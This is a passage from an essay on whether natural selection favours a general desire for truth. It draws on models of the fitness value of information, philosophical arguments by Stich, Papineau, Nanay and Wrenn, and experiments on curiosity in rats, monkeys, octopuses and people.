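In the table, the general creature learns all 1,000 facts. Real creatures meet more facts than they have time to learn, so for them we should compare the gain per fact learned. The general creature gains 4 per fact. The selective creature with $h = 0.5$ gains 2,296 from 104 facts, or about 22 per fact. If both have time to learn only 104 facts, the selective creature still gains 2,296, while the general creature, which takes facts as they come, gains 416. The selective creature now wins with the same cue it lost with in the table. The general creature would need time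 to learn 574 facts to match it.

The selective creature looks at nearly ten facts for every one it learns, so it needs plenty to choose from. If facts are scarce and there is ample time to learn them, the earlier comparison applies. The two cases differ because a creature with no room to spare has to give up one fact to learn another. An unmarked fact that brings 2.8 units on average is worth learning if learning it uses up only 1 unit, but not if it takes the place of a marked fact that would have brought a net gain of 22.

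Some other models of limited capacity give a compatible result. *Subjective Information and Survival in a Simulated Biological System* describes work in which organisms do best by using as much information as possible, unless the model includes a penalty for processing it, in which case they have to trade reward against that penalty.

A creature could also combine the two dispositions by learning the marked facts first, then unmarked ones if it has room. With $h = 0.5$, this beats taking facts as they come unless the creature has room for more than about 955 of the 1,000. Even with room for all of them, it loses only the 100 units it used for checking. A strong interest in subjects that look promising, with a weak interest in everything else, is therefore a serious competitor to both simple dispositions.

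The model leaves out how facts affect one another's value. If facts are useful mainly in combination, missing some of them does more harm than it does in the model. A creature that has learned only five of ten useful facts has less than a quarter of the possible pairs. This favours the general creature. But later facts may add less than earlier ones. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) finds, in a model of a population in a changing environment, that each further unit of information adds to fitness, but by less than the one before. If so, the selective creature can get much of the benefit from the first few facts, and eventually one more fact, though still useful, isn't worth the effort of learning it.

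### Gains that multiply across generations

So far $V$ has been an average, which suits someone collecting food, because gains in food add up. But a lineage grows by multiplication, because each generation's offspring have offspring of their own. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny, 2023) gives the example of a population that in each generation is equally likely to double or to shrink to a third of its size. One doubling and one shrinking leave the population at two-thirds of its original size, so in the long run it will almost certainly die out. Its average size still grows by a factor of 7/6 each generation (the average of 2 and 1/3), but this is misleading because very rare runs of luck dominate the average.

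Rare windfalls are therefore worth less to a lineage than their average suggests. Suppose that a habit of collecting facts costs a lineage 4% of its offspring in every generation, and that once in a hundred generations one of the facts allows all its members to leave six times as many offspring as usual. The average effect is

$$0.96 \times (0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 6) = 1.008$$

so the habit seems to pay. Over a typical hundred generations, however, the lineage ends up at $0.96^{100} \times 6$, or about 10%, of the size it would have reached without the habit.

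For truths that prevent a disaster, the effect is the opposite. Suppose that once in a hundred generations a drought kills 90% of people who don't know about a distant spring, and that keeping up this knowledge reduces offspring by 2% in every generation. The ignorant have higher average fitness, 0.991 against 0.98. But over a typical hundred generations, one drought cuts the ignorant lineage to 10% of the size it would otherwise have reached, while keeping up the knowledge cuts the other lineage to $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. The lineage with the knowledge ends up about a third larger. James's traveller, starving in the woods, is someone whom a truth saves from disaster, so an evolutionary argument built on cases like his is stronger than one built on lucky finds.

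This correction applies only to risks that the whole lineage shares. In *The fitness value of information*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2018) distinguish risks like drought, which strike everyone together, from risks like predation, which mostly strike individuals separately. When each individual's luck is separate, good and bad luck largely cancel out within every generation, so the ordinary average is a fair guide. Eliassen (2009) describes an arctic fox that may find a starved reindeer, a large but rare supply of food. If different foxes find carcasses at different times, a habit of searching can be worthwhile even though most foxes find none in a given month. The simple model is therefore roughly right for a truth that helps one person in a hundred in each generation, but wrong for a truth that helps everyone once in a hundred generations.

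Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in *The fitness value of information*, define a measure that takes account of this multiplication. The fitness value of a cue is the most fitness that natural selection would favour giving up for the ability to detect and respond to it. They calculate it as the increase in the average logarithm of growth, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying growth rates.

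In their main example, two kinds of year, say wet and dry, are equally common, and an organism can develop into either a wet-year form or a dry-year form. The wet-year form has a fitness of 5 in wet years and 1 in dry years, and the dry-year form has a fitness of 1 in wet years and 3 in dry years. Without a forecast, average fitness over a single generation is highest, at 3, when every organism takes the wet-year form. With a perfect forecast, the average is 4. In the long run, a lineage without a forecast does best when 62.5% of its members take the wet-year form. It then multiplies by about 2.47 per generation, against 3.87 with the forecast. Selection would therefore favour the ability to forecast even if it reduced the number of offspring by up to about 36%, whereas going by single-generation averages, the limit would be 25%.

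Mixing forms in this way is called bet-hedging, and it is an alternative to learning. Some desert plants produce seeds that germinate in different years, so that one drought can't kill them all. Lacoste and colleagues model a similar case in bacteria, where a few cells lie dormant and survive an antibiotic that kills growing cells. If the antibiotic arrives in 10% of periods, the best share of dormant cells in their model is 20%. The bacteria don't have to detect anything, so they don't need sensors, which take resources to make. An unpredictable environment may therefore favour variety among individuals instead of a desire to find out more.

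Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues also prove that the fitness value of a cue can't exceed its mutual information with the environment, which is how much the cue reduces uncertainty about the conditions that affect fitness. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities, and can at most double a lineage's growth. The total amount of information in a fact doesn't indicate how valuable it is. They point out that the time of sunrise on Mars contains as much information as the time of sunrise on Earth, but hardly any species on Earth has a use for it.

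This limit is low for rare events. A perfect warning of something that happens in one generation in a hundred carries only about 0.08 bits per generation, so it can raise the growth of a lineage that already hedges as well as possible by at most 5.8% per generation, however deadly the event is. If the ability to get such warnings reduced each generation's offspring by a tenth, selection could not favour it for that purpose alone. A general desire for truth that reduced offspring by that much would need many different uses to make up for the loss.

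The mutual-information limit holds when every individual observes the same cue. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019), in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells*, show that signals that individuals sense separately add more to fitness, on average, than their mutual information, because individuals that happen to get better signals leave more descendants. People usually learn different things, so the limit may be too strict for them.

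Some models measure the value of gathering information in a particular case. *The value of information gathering in phage–bacteria warfare* describes simulated competition between viruses that infect bacteria. One kind follows a fixed strategy and releases 15 new viruses when it bursts a cell, while the other adjusts its strategy to its surroundings but releases fewer. The adaptable kind wins until the number it releases per cell falls to between 12 and 13, so gathering information is worth between 13% and 20% of the viruses released. No comparable figure exists for a human desire for truth, and the viruses gather information only about conditions that affect their own reproduction.

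Even where general learning would be beneficial, an individual may have trouble discovering this from experience. Field and Bonsall point out that when a few large gains make up most of the average, a typical observation may bring a loss, so an animal that follows a rule of thumb based on typical results may not benefit from collecting information. In the model with one useful fact in a hundred, a creature that learns 100 facts has a 37% chance of finding nothing useful among them. If it kept learning only while its recent learning had been useful, it would often give up too soon. An inherited desire for truth that did not depend on recent results would prevent this, provided that learning a fact was beneficial on average.

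## The case that natural selection favours useful beliefs, not truth as such

Most philosophers of mind have assumed that natural selection favours animals whose beliefs are true. W. V. Quine joked that creatures who are always wrong in their inductions have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency" to die before reproducing. *The selective advantage of representing correctly* (Nanay 2023) contrasts this remark with Stephen Stich's 1990 claim that natural selection "does not care about truth; it cares only about reproductive success". On Stich's view, selection favours true beliefs only where they are useful, and it favours equally useful false beliefs just as much.

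Philosophers who share this view argue that reliable beliefs take too many resources to be worth having on every subject, that some errors are good for an animal, and that some property other than truth might make beliefs more useful to us. Most of these arguments are about how accurate an animal's beliefs should be, so they need a further step to show how much the animal should want to find out.

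### What reliability costs

When Papineau suggested that selection had favoured truth-seeking as such, a number of his colleagues objected that high reliability is expensive. Evolution should therefore have balanced the worth of truth against the cost of getting it and the importance of the subject. They usually cited a 1991 paper by Peter Godfrey-Smith, which Papineau calls "Signal, Detection, Action". (In his curriculum vitae, Godfrey-Smith (2026) gives the title as "Signal, Decision, Action".)

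Improving beliefs takes energy, among other resources. Wilkins and Griffiths point out in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains* that the human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its oxygen. Energy used to improve beliefs cannot be used to make eggs or sperm, or to repair damaged tissue. If a little more energy would increase fitness more in one of those uses, selection should favour using it there instead of on better beliefs.

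Godfrey-Smith also distinguished two kinds of reliability that animals often have to trade off. A belief-forming system has high "Cartesian" reliability if its beliefs are usually true, so that $\Pr(p \mid Bp)$ is high, where $Bp$ again means that the animal believes $p$. It has high "Jamesian" reliability if it seldom misses a truth, so that $\Pr(Bp \mid p)$ is high. Nanay imagines an animal that can eat only apples. If apples are scarce and nothing else looks like them, the animal should make sure it never overlooks one. If apples are plentiful but so are poisonous mushrooms that look like them, it should make sure whatever it takes for an apple really is one.

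Only a true belief satisfies the desire for truth in Papineau's formula, so that desire gives no guidance on whether to risk an error or form no opinion. In a wood full of poisonous mushrooms, however, an error is much worse than having no opinion.

Papineau accepts that his colleagues have a reasonable point, but replies that evolution often produces less than the best design. A mind that wanted each truth only according to its importance and the effort of finding it might have been better. But he conjectures that accurate information was so important to creatures with means-end reasoning that selection favoured a desire for truth in general. Similarly, he says, it might be better if people wanted only sex that was likely to lead to healthy offspring, but they evolved a simpler desire for sex.

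Papineau himself calls this a conjecture. Evolution does produce imperfect designs, but that would equally well explain a mind that wanted too little truth, or truth on the wrong subjects. He needs a reason to think that a desire for truth that depended on the truth's importance and the effort of finding it would have been harder to evolve, or more likely to fail. The comparison with sex doesn't provide one, because sexual desire is selective. Most people feel none for their siblings, for example. He also appeals to the concept of knowledge, which ignores effort and importance, but the need to pick out good informants would explain that too.

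Papineau's definition of desire suggests a better reply. If a desire is only one preference among many, a hunter can want truth regardless of its cost and still weigh that cost when he acts, because he also wants food and rest. His other desires can also make some truths matter more to him than others. He may want to know both whether there is a tiger in the tree and how many leaves the tree has, but his wish not to be eaten gives him a further reason to find out about the tiger. Competition among simple desires can therefore produce roughly the balance that Papineau's colleagues expected. Papineau finds it hard to imagine a realistic human outlook that ignores cost and importance. This reply works only if other desires can outweigh the desire for truth, so the objection from cost still limits the strength of the desire that selection could have favoured.

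### Errors that pay

Stich's best-known argument is that it is often "better to be safe (and wrong) than sorry". Nanay illustrates it with two mice, one of which is much jumpier than the other. Suppose that a mouse hears a rustle. If it flees, it loses 1 unit of feeding. If it stays and there is a cat, it loses 100 units on average, since the cat sometimes catches it. With these invented numbers, the payoffs are:

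| | Cat | No cat |
|---|---|---|
| Flee | −1 | −1 |
| Stay | −100 | 0 |

Suppose also that cats cause 5 rustles in every 100. The jumpy mouse believes every rustle is a cat and always flees, so it is wrong 95 times and loses 100 units. The calmer mouse waits until it can smell a cat and see whiskers. It never has a false alarm, but it misses two of the five cats, so it loses 3 units by fleeing and 200 by staying. The calmer mouse therefore loses about twice as much as the jumpy one, even though it is right 98% of the time rather than 5%.

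The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought false beliefs were rarely an advantage, while Nanay thinks they often are. The answer depends on the losses involved. If food is so scarce that the mouse loses more than about 2 units each time it flees, the calmer mouse does better.

Even the jumpy mouse could benefit from the truth. If it could safely find out whether there was a cat, it would flee 5 times instead of 100 and lose only 5 units. The information would be worth up to 0.95 units per rustle, nearly as much as the mouse now loses each time it flees. So a cautious animal may also gain from a desire to find out if it can look without much danger, though with cats, looking may be the most dangerous thing to do.

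Caution doesn't require false beliefs. A person who hears a rustle can believe there is only a 5% chance of a predator and leave anyway. McKay and Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, exclude such policies of caution when they ask whether any false beliefs are adaptive in themselves. They also exclude delusions caused by a breakdown in how a person forms beliefs. To qualify, a false belief must itself have been systematically useful in the evolutionary past.

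McKay and Dennett illustrate the last condition with a car mirror that makes things look further away than they are. The distortion is a side effect of giving the driver a wider view, so the mirror doesn't qualify as a model of adaptive misbelief. An alarm clock that secretly set itself ten minutes fast during the night would come closer, since its owner would benefit from the wrong time. They conclude that, of the possible cases they survey, only positive illusions qualify. These are people's unrealistically favourable beliefs about themselves and their prospects.

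If they are right, a desire for truth could do harm on at least one subject. A man who carefully tested his own abilities might lose the benefit of overrating them. Selection might then have favoured curiosity about most things together with some reluctance to examine oneself too closely. This would be a fairly narrow exception to a general desire for truth.

### The price of finer distinctions

An animal may also make errors because it tries to distinguish things that a more cautious animal treats alike. In *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, Roche and Sober imagine two frogs that live among flies and small pellets that look like them. The safe frog has a single belief for both, "that's a fly or a pellet", which is never false, and it eats whatever prompts that belief. The risky frog tries to tell them apart and eats only what it takes to be a fly, but is sometimes mistaken.

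Let $s_1$ be the share of objects that are flies and $s_2$ the share that are pellets. Eating a fly brings a benefit $b$, and eating a pellet does harm $c$. The risky frog takes a fly for a pellet with probability $e_1$, and a pellet for a fly with probability $e_2$. It is fitter than the safe frog exactly when

$$c\,s_2(1-e_2) > b\,s_1 e_1$$

The left-hand side is the harm the risky frog avoids by refusing pellets, and the right-hand side is the food it loses by refusing flies. Suppose there are 40 flies and 60 pellets, eating a fly gains a frog 2 units, eating a pellet loses it 3, and the risky frog misidentifies a tenth of each. The safe frog eats everything and gets 80 − 180 = −100 units. The risky frog eats 36 flies and 6 pellets and gets 72 − 18 = 54 units.

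The risky frog can do better than the safe frog even if it is nearly always wrong. In one of Roche and Sober's examples, pellets are five times as common as flies, and eating a pellet does forty times as much harm as eating a fly does good. A risky frog that mistook 99% of flies for pellets and 99% of pellets for flies would still do better, because it would occasionally refuse a pellet.

Roche and Sober claim only that this is possible, though they think suitable conditions are common in nature. Many animals live among more harmful things than nourishing ones, and a harmful meal often hurts more than a nourishing one helps. They also show that when all the animals are deciding whether to believe the same proposition, and are better off believing it when it is true, the fittest animal is the one that makes no errors.

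Their result concerns accuracy. It counts against avoiding error by never committing to a belief, but not against wanting the truth. The risky frog does better because it tries to answer a question that the safe frog never considers, and a creature that wanted to know more would take the same risk.

### Perception that evolved to guide choices

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens, the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and colleagues take the case against accuracy further, arguing that human senses evolved to hide objective reality and guide useful behaviour. Their evidence comes from mathematical models and simulated games in which two organisms take turns choosing territories. Each territory contains, say, between 0 and 100 units of a resource such as water, but the organisms can perceive only a few categories, such as four colours. More water isn't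 always better, because an animal can drown as well as die of thirst.

The "Truth" organism works out the most probable amount of water behind each colour and picks the territory where that amount would be best for it. The "Fitness-only" organism works out the average payoff for each colour, weighting the payoff of each possible amount by its probability, and picks the territory with the highest average.

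An invented case shows how useful beliefs can differ from true ones. The payoff is 10 at 50 units of water and falls by 1 for every 5 units above or below that.

| Colour | Possible amounts of water, with probabilities | Payoff at the most probable amount | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 50 (0.4), 0 (0.3), 100 (0.3) | 10 | 4 |
| Red | 30 (0.4), 40 (0.3), 60 (0.3) | 6 | 7.2 |

The Truth organism chooses green and gets 4 on average. The Fitness-only organism chooses red and gets 7.2.

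Prakash and colleagues prove a theorem that, in their view, refutes the claim that natural selection favours accurate perception. They cite 2010 simulations by Hoffman and two co-authors as examples of the same result. They also find that the pressure against accurate perception increases as the world, the senses, or the way payoffs change over time becomes more complex. In one of their examples, accurate perception gives the lowest expected payoff.

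The strategies' names make the result sound more surprising than it is. Both organisms receive the same sensations, and the Fitness-only organism relies on correct probabilities for the amount of water. The Truth organism does worse because it ignores everything except its best guess. The forager who compared digging for roots with walking to the fig tree also weighed payoffs by their probabilities, and she cared about the truth about the figs.

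The organisms in this game also cannot gather more information. If the Fitness-only organism could find out how much water was in the green territory, it would choose green when there were 50 units and red otherwise. Its average would be $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 7.2 = 8.32$, which is 1.12 more than it gets without that information. The theorem is therefore about how to use limited information, and leaves open how much an organism should want to learn more.

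Prakash and colleagues also assume that the organism knows what each amount of water is worth to it. The argument for a general desire for truth concerns facts whose payoffs nobody can foresee, and an organism can't calculate the expected payoff of a fact without some idea of what it might be used for.

### Whether truth and fitness are rivals

Wilkins and Griffiths think it is a mistake to contrast truth with fitness. Some frogs signal by raising a back leg and waving the foot. A biologist can ask whether this evolved because it is quiet, and so doesn't attract predators, or because other frogs can notice it in noisy places. The second explanation is probably right, since leg-waving species tend to live in fast, noisy streams. But it makes no sense to ask whether leg-waving evolved for this advantage or for fitness, because the advantage is how it increased fitness. Wilkins and Griffiths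 argue that having true beliefs is likewise one of the ways animals increase their fitness, like breathing efficiently.

The jumpy mouse fits this account. Each false alarm loses it a unit of feeding, and it benefits only on the five occasions when it is right. It tolerates the errors because it can't otherwise be sure of reacting on all five. Positive illusions are harder to explain this way, because the false belief itself is supposed to bring the benefit. Wilkins and Griffiths say that some apparent failures to track truth are secondary adaptations, which could have evolved only in creatures that selection had already shaped to have mostly true beliefs.

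They define the best an animal can do as obtaining "as much relevant truth as they can afford" with no more error than this requires. They apply the definition to commonsense beliefs, which guide everyday action, and don't think it vindicates moral or religious beliefs. Selection did not directly favour true beliefs about quantum physics either, but they think people can justify scientific methods with the same abilities that serve them well in ordinary life.

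This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that evolved minds get everyday things right, but the word "relevant" makes it much less helpful to Papineau. An animal that obtained as much relevant truth as its resources allowed would still not count blades of grass. Nanay's own, even narrower claim is that selection favours correct representations when they directly guide an action, as when an animal judges an apple's position, size and weight in order to pick it up.

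But an animal that can't tell which truths are relevant may still do best to learn widely, if learning takes little enough effort. Someone can therefore agree with Wilkins and Griffiths about accuracy and still hold that selection favoured a general desire for truth.

### Properties that might serve us better than truth

Stich has a more radical argument. Suppose Harry's plane leaves at 7:45 and is going to crash. If he correctly believes that it leaves at 7:45, he will catch it and die, but if he wrongly believes that it leaves at 8:45, he will miss it and live. We can define a property, true\*, that is the same as truth except that it swaps the conditions for these two beliefs. The belief that the plane leaves at 8:45 is true\* if the plane leaves at 7:45, and the belief that it leaves at 7:45 is true\* if it leaves at 8:45. Harry would be better off with true\* beliefs than with true ones.

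There are countless properties like this, one for every way of pairing beliefs with possible facts. Stich thinks that anyone who recommends truth as a means to our ends has to show that it serves us better than all of them, and not only better than falsehood. (Hilary Kornblith's answer is that anyone who has goals of any kind has an interest in truth.)

Loewer (1993), in *The Value of Truth*, replies that Harry is like someone who loses a good bet. In Loewer's version, the plane is equally likely to leave at eight or nine, and an eight o'clock plane has a 2% chance of crashing. Using Loewer's values for each outcome, Harry can expect 9.9 units if he decides when to leave home without finding out the flight time, 10.4 if he learns the true time, and only about 9 if he aims for the belief that is true\*. He would therefore do better not to inquire than to aim for the true\* belief.

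Loewer grants that Harry would do better with whichever belief about the departure time led to the best result than with a true one. That belief would get him to the airport on time unless the plane was going to crash. But Harry can't aim at such beliefs unless he has evidence about the crash, and then he is relying on a further truth. Natural selection is similarly limited. It can favour a bias that helps regularly, like the jumpy mouse's, but a hereditary tendency to get departure times wrong would make people miss many more safe flights than fatal ones.

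Like Good's theorem, Loewer's argument covers only truths that bear on a decision. He says that it "does not show that truth in general has any value". It answers Stich's doubts about whether it is useful to believe the truth about trains and planes, but it gives no reason to want useless truths.

Wrenn agrees that Stich's argument fails. A moped can be a good way of getting to work even if there are better ways, and truth could likewise be useful without being the most useful property. But in *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* (2010), Wrenn uses Stich's truth-like properties to argue that truth isn't what makes beliefs useful. Wrenn compares truth to the colour of a hammer. If one company makes sturdy blue hammers and another makes fragile yellow ones, the blue hammers are better for driving nails because they are sturdy, not because they are blue.

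He calls a belief about how to achieve something "helpful" if acting on it would achieve it. Not all true beliefs are helpful. You may believe truly that aspirin will relieve your headache, but if a prankster has filled the aspirin bottle with sugar pills, acting on this belief won't relieve it. Some false beliefs are helpful by luck. If you already know that a belief is helpful, learning that it is also true doesn't make success any more likely:

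$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{helpful and true}) = P(\text{success} \mid \text{helpful}) = 1$$

Wrenn concludes that helpfulness "screens off" truth, which means that truth makes no causal difference to success once we take helpfulness into account.

Wrenn anticipates the objection that helpfulness is an artificial property. He replies that truth is just as untidy, because beliefs about water, prime numbers and Socrates are connected with their subjects in very different ways. But his reply doesn't address the main weakness in his argument, which is that he defines helpfulness by success. We could define an "effective" hammer as one that would drive in the nail if someone swung it. Effectiveness would then screen off sturdiness in the same way, and Wrenn's test would imply that sturdiness doesn't help to drive nails.

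Even if Wrenn is right that selection favoured helpful beliefs, and that true beliefs spread only because they are often helpful, selection could still have favoured a desire for truth. Wrenn points out that if blue hammers tend to be sturdy, and colour is easier to see than sturdiness, people who want a sturdy hammer have a reason to look for a blue one. A taste for sweet food helped human ancestors in a similar way, although the food's energy, not its sweetness, kept them alive. If people who sought truth ended up with more helpful beliefs, a gene for seeking truth could have spread even if being true wasn't what made those beliefs helpful.

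### Copying instead of finding out

One of the most direct tests of how much an animal should try to learn was a computer tournament whose results Luke Rendell, Kevin Laland and colleagues published in *Science* in 2010. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, which describes a later competition in an extended version of the same simulated world, explains that each entry is a set of rules for simulated individuals. An individual can use a behaviour it already knows and collect the payoff (EXPLOIT), try to discover a new one by trial and error (INNOVATE), or observe what others do (OBSERVE).

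According to a reader's comment on *The Limits of Curiosity* (Elizabeth, 2011), the winning strategies in the original tournament tended to copy others instead of innovating, and to learn little and exploit a lot, under a very broad range of conditions. The reader took this to suggest that the contestants had overestimated how useful curiosity is.

Copying can work so well because individuals who are collecting payoffs mostly use the best behaviour they know, so anyone who watches them is choosing from behaviours that others have already tested. Someone who experiments alone has to try the bad ones too. But copying depends on somebody else making the discovery first. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that theorists at first regarded copiers as scroungers living off information that others had worked to produce, although later models found conditions in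 which copying benefits the whole population. The reader who summarised the tournament also thought that curiosity was crucial to a population's long-term success, even if the best amount for an individual was uncertain. Selection among individuals might therefore leave people less curious than would be best for the group.

The tournament is evidence against spending a lot of time discovering things for oneself, but it is weaker evidence against a desire for truth, because people can also satisfy that desire by asking others. A traveller who asks a neighbour where the spring is may want the truth just as much as one who searches for it. The simulated individuals also learn only behaviours, which they can use for a payoff. They never learn facts like the number of blades of grass in a garden, so the tournament can't show whether learning such facts would be beneficial in case one proved useful.

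Real people don't behave quite like the winning strategies. In laboratory experiments by several independent research groups, people copied less than would have maximised their payoffs. We would expect this if people like to find things out for themselves, but also if they trust their own judgement too much.

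## What animal and human curiosity shows about the reach of the desire

If natural selection gave animals or people a desire to find things out beyond their present needs, they should sometimes act on it when they have nothing immediate to gain. Psychologists have reported such behaviour since the 1890s. It is harder to tell how far the desire extends, because an animal that explores when it isn't hungry may still ignore nearly all the truths it could learn.

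### Exploration without a present need

In *Natural curiosity* (2023), the philosopher Jennifer Nagel collects evidence from many species. In a 1925 experiment, rats went without food for 24 hours and then returned to their cages, where food lay in the open. If the bedding was fresh, they explored it before they ate. In a 1931 experiment, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty crossed a painfully electrified floor to explore new areas. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne observed that play and exploration appear too early in life for young animals to have learned to associate them with food or other basic needs.

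A rat that has just been down the left arm of a Y-shaped maze usually tries the right arm next. This preference largely disappears if both arms lead quickly to the same place, so the rat is attracted to the place it hasn't visited lately rather than to the change of direction. Nagel points out that this is a good habit for a forager, since the longer an animal has been away from a place, the more likely it is that food has appeared there. A well-fed rat therefore explores roughly where a hungry rat should look, even though it has no present use for what it finds.

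An animal that handles a strange object may have mistaken it for food. In the 1960s two researchers gave wooden blocks, steel chains and rubber tubing to zoo animals of more than 200 species. Many of the animals bit or chewed the objects, which makes it hard to tell whether they were curious or trying to eat. A later experiment addressed this problem by offering octopuses both shellfish and plastic toys. The octopuses were more likely to feel the shellfish when they were hungry, but they explored the toys equally often whether they were hungry or full. They were probably not looking for food when they touched the toys, though they could have been checking for danger. In a 1950 experiment, rhesus monkeys worked at a mechanical puzzle with six catches and levers until they could reliably open it, although they could see from the start that it contained no food.

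*Learning During Exploration* (Renner, 1988) gives the clearest case of apparently useless exploration that later helped an animal. Renner compared rats from plain cages with rats raised among wooden toys, pieces of tunnel and metal enclosures. Both groups had two days to explore an arena with a hidden exit under a box that a rat could enter only from the top. On the third day, he chased them with a noisy remote-controlled car. According to Nagel, only the rats raised with objects escaped within the three-minute limit.

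Handling the toys brought these rats no food or safety at the time, and nobody could have predicted from the toys that they would later help a rat escape from a car. The evolutionary argument depends on this pattern. But Renner varied what the rats could explore, not how much they wanted to explore. Rats that grow up with toys probably also get more exercise, so they may have been stronger or bolder as well as better informed. To show that curiosity itself helped, researchers would have to raise rats in identical surroundings and find that the more curious ones escaped more often.

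Psychologists call learning without any reward "latent learning". Wang and Hayden (2020), in *Latent learning, cognitive maps, and curiosity*, propose that the purpose of curiosity is to motivate latent learning. By gathering a lot of information for no particular purpose, an animal builds a mental map of its surroundings, which it can later use for purposes it did not foresee. A rat that has learned only the turns that lead to its food is stuck if something blocks the way, but a rat with a map can find another route.

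### Why curiosity may help when rewards are rare

An animal could also learn a great deal by looking for food, without a separate motive to find things out. Nagel uses computer programs that learn from rewards to explain when this is enough. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, with a reward only for winning. It did this without curiosity because chess games end soon enough for that reward to guide learning. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player needs a long, precise series of movements to reach even the first reward, and random movements succeed about once in 500,000 attempts. An average person scores about 4,700 points. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, had scored no points after a million rounds of training, while programs that also receive an internal reward for surprise do well. Nagel thinks natural environments are more like this game than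 like chess, because food and mates are rare and an animal may need a long chain of actions to get them.

Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, makes the same point with a baby who sees a box of sweets on top of a kitchen cupboard. If the baby tries to get closer to the sweets, he will crawl to the foot of the cupboard and reach up in vain. He would do better to forget the sweets for a few months and play, because he will then learn to walk, push chairs and climb. A robot in one experiment faced a similar problem, since it could move an out-of-reach ball only by pushing a joystick that controlled a toy crane. Rewarding the robot for moving the ball would have been useless, because almost nothing it could do moved the ball. The researchers instead programmed it to practise whatever it was getting better at, regardless of the ball. It began with its own hand,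 went on to the joystick and the crane, and was moving the ball within hours.

These examples show that a motive unrelated to any present goal can help a learner reach goals it could not have reached directly, but they don't show how often this happens in nature. As Nagel notes, people design video games to appeal to human curiosity, so a curious program has an advantage in them. The robot's surroundings also contained a chain of learnable objects that happened to end at the ball. Oudeyer cites simulations in which internal rewards of this kind evolved because they improved reproduction in changing environments. These simulations bear more directly on the evolutionary argument, but they don't show what drawbacks curiosity had for any real species.

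### Paying for news that makes no difference

Tommy Blanchard and colleagues measured how much monkeys would give up for information by letting them gamble for juice or water. The monkeys could choose to learn immediately whether they had won, although the drink would come no sooner. According to the University of Rochester's *Curious monkeys share our thirst for knowledge* (2015), they would sacrifice a surprisingly large part of the possible prize to find out quickly, and they were more curious when more was at stake.

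One explanation is that the monkeys had come to like the signal for a win because a drink always followed it, just as a dog comes to respond to a bell that rings before its food. To avoid this problem, Wang and Hayden (2019), in *Monkeys are curious about counterfactual outcomes*, tested whether monkeys wanted to know what an option they had not chosen would have brought them, which is information that does not signal a drink. They count an animal as curious if it gives up some reward for information, the information has no immediate use, and it gives up more when there is more to learn. As Nagel reports, the monkeys gave up juice in proportion to the information they gained. An even gamble is the most informative because its result is the hardest to predict. On the standard measure, its result carries one bit of information, while the result of a gamble with a 90% chance of winning carries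 only about 0.47 bits. A monkey that gave up juice in exact proportion to the information would give up about half as much to learn the second result as to learn the first.

People do something similar. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 40 people repeatedly played a lottery with an even chance of winning 20 cents or nothing. While they waited for each result, they watched five cards turn over, one every three seconds. They could choose a set whose colours revealed whether they had won or a set whose colours meant nothing. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the researchers took out of any winnings. The participants knew that the cards could not affect the result.

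Participants chose the informative cards in 44% of rounds. The four prices, one of which was zero, came up equally often, so even if participants always chose these cards when they were free, they must have paid for them in at least a quarter of the other rounds. They bought fewer as the price rose, and on average gave up 2.9% of the available winnings. Someone who always chose the informative cards would have given up about 11%. The desire to know was therefore real but fairly weak, and it varied considerably from person to person. A second experiment with 40 other people gave almost the same average.

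In these gambles, the useless news was about money or juice. Other experiments test curiosity about more trivial matters. Nagel describes one by Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan in which people waited in a room with 30 pens, some of which gave a mildly painful shock when clicked. Pens with red stickers always gave a shock, those with green stickers never did, and those with yellow stickers might or might not. In four minutes, people clicked an average of 4.2 yellow pens, 1.7 green ones and 1.0 red ones, though they had no use for knowing which yellow pens gave shocks. In another experiment, people accepted some risk of an electric shock to learn the answer to a trivia question or the secret of a magic trick, and the more curious they were, the greater the risk they accepted.

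People get much of this kind of information from talking to one another. Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge and surprise*, cites evidence that much conversation has no obvious practical purpose and that listeners say "oh" more than once a minute, usually to show that they have learned something. Conversation thus shows how many truths of no foreseeable use people learn with very little effort. The time they spend on it doesn't measure their curiosity, though, because conversation also keeps friendships going.

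### Random noise and the target of curiosity

Curious creatures don't simply want as much information as they can get, though these experiments might suggest that they do. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the example of a television that shows only random noise, on a screen of a million dots, each equally likely to be black or white. Every picture carries a million bits of information, because the earlier pictures don't help to predict the next one. In this technical sense, you would get far more information from watching the screen for a second than from learning that there is a tiger in the tree. Yet people soon find the noise boring. They also find a dark room boring, which provides almost no information.

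Researchers have proposed several accounts of what curiosity tracks instead. Nagel treats it as an appetite for surprise. Animals learn mainly by correcting expectations that turn out to be wrong, so they usually learn something when they are surprised. If surprise itself feels rewarding, an animal will look for situations in which it has something to learn. It won't watch the television for long, because it has no expectation about any particular dot that the screen could prove wrong.

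A creature that seeks surprise could get endless small surprises without learning anything that lasts. Programs rewarded for surprise can get stuck flipping a coin or changing television channels, because they can never fully predict what will come next. Oudeyer sees this as a weakness of using novelty and surprise to guide exploration, since much of what is novel or surprising in the real world is impossible to learn. Nagel answers that animals can learn to pass up small surprises now for greater ones later. A coin toss has no further consequences, but clicking a pen teaches you something lasting about that pen, so it could surprise you later by behaving differently. She concedes that people do sometimes get stuck changing channels.

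Schmidhuber and Oudeyer think that a curious creature prefers activities in which its predictions are improving. Someone who guesses the colour of each dot on the noisy screen will still be wrong half the time after a year. In the dark room he is never wrong, so he can't improve there either. But if he is learning to read animal tracks, and his error rate falls from 40% to 25% in a week, he should want to continue. When he stops improving, he should lose interest and turn to something else.

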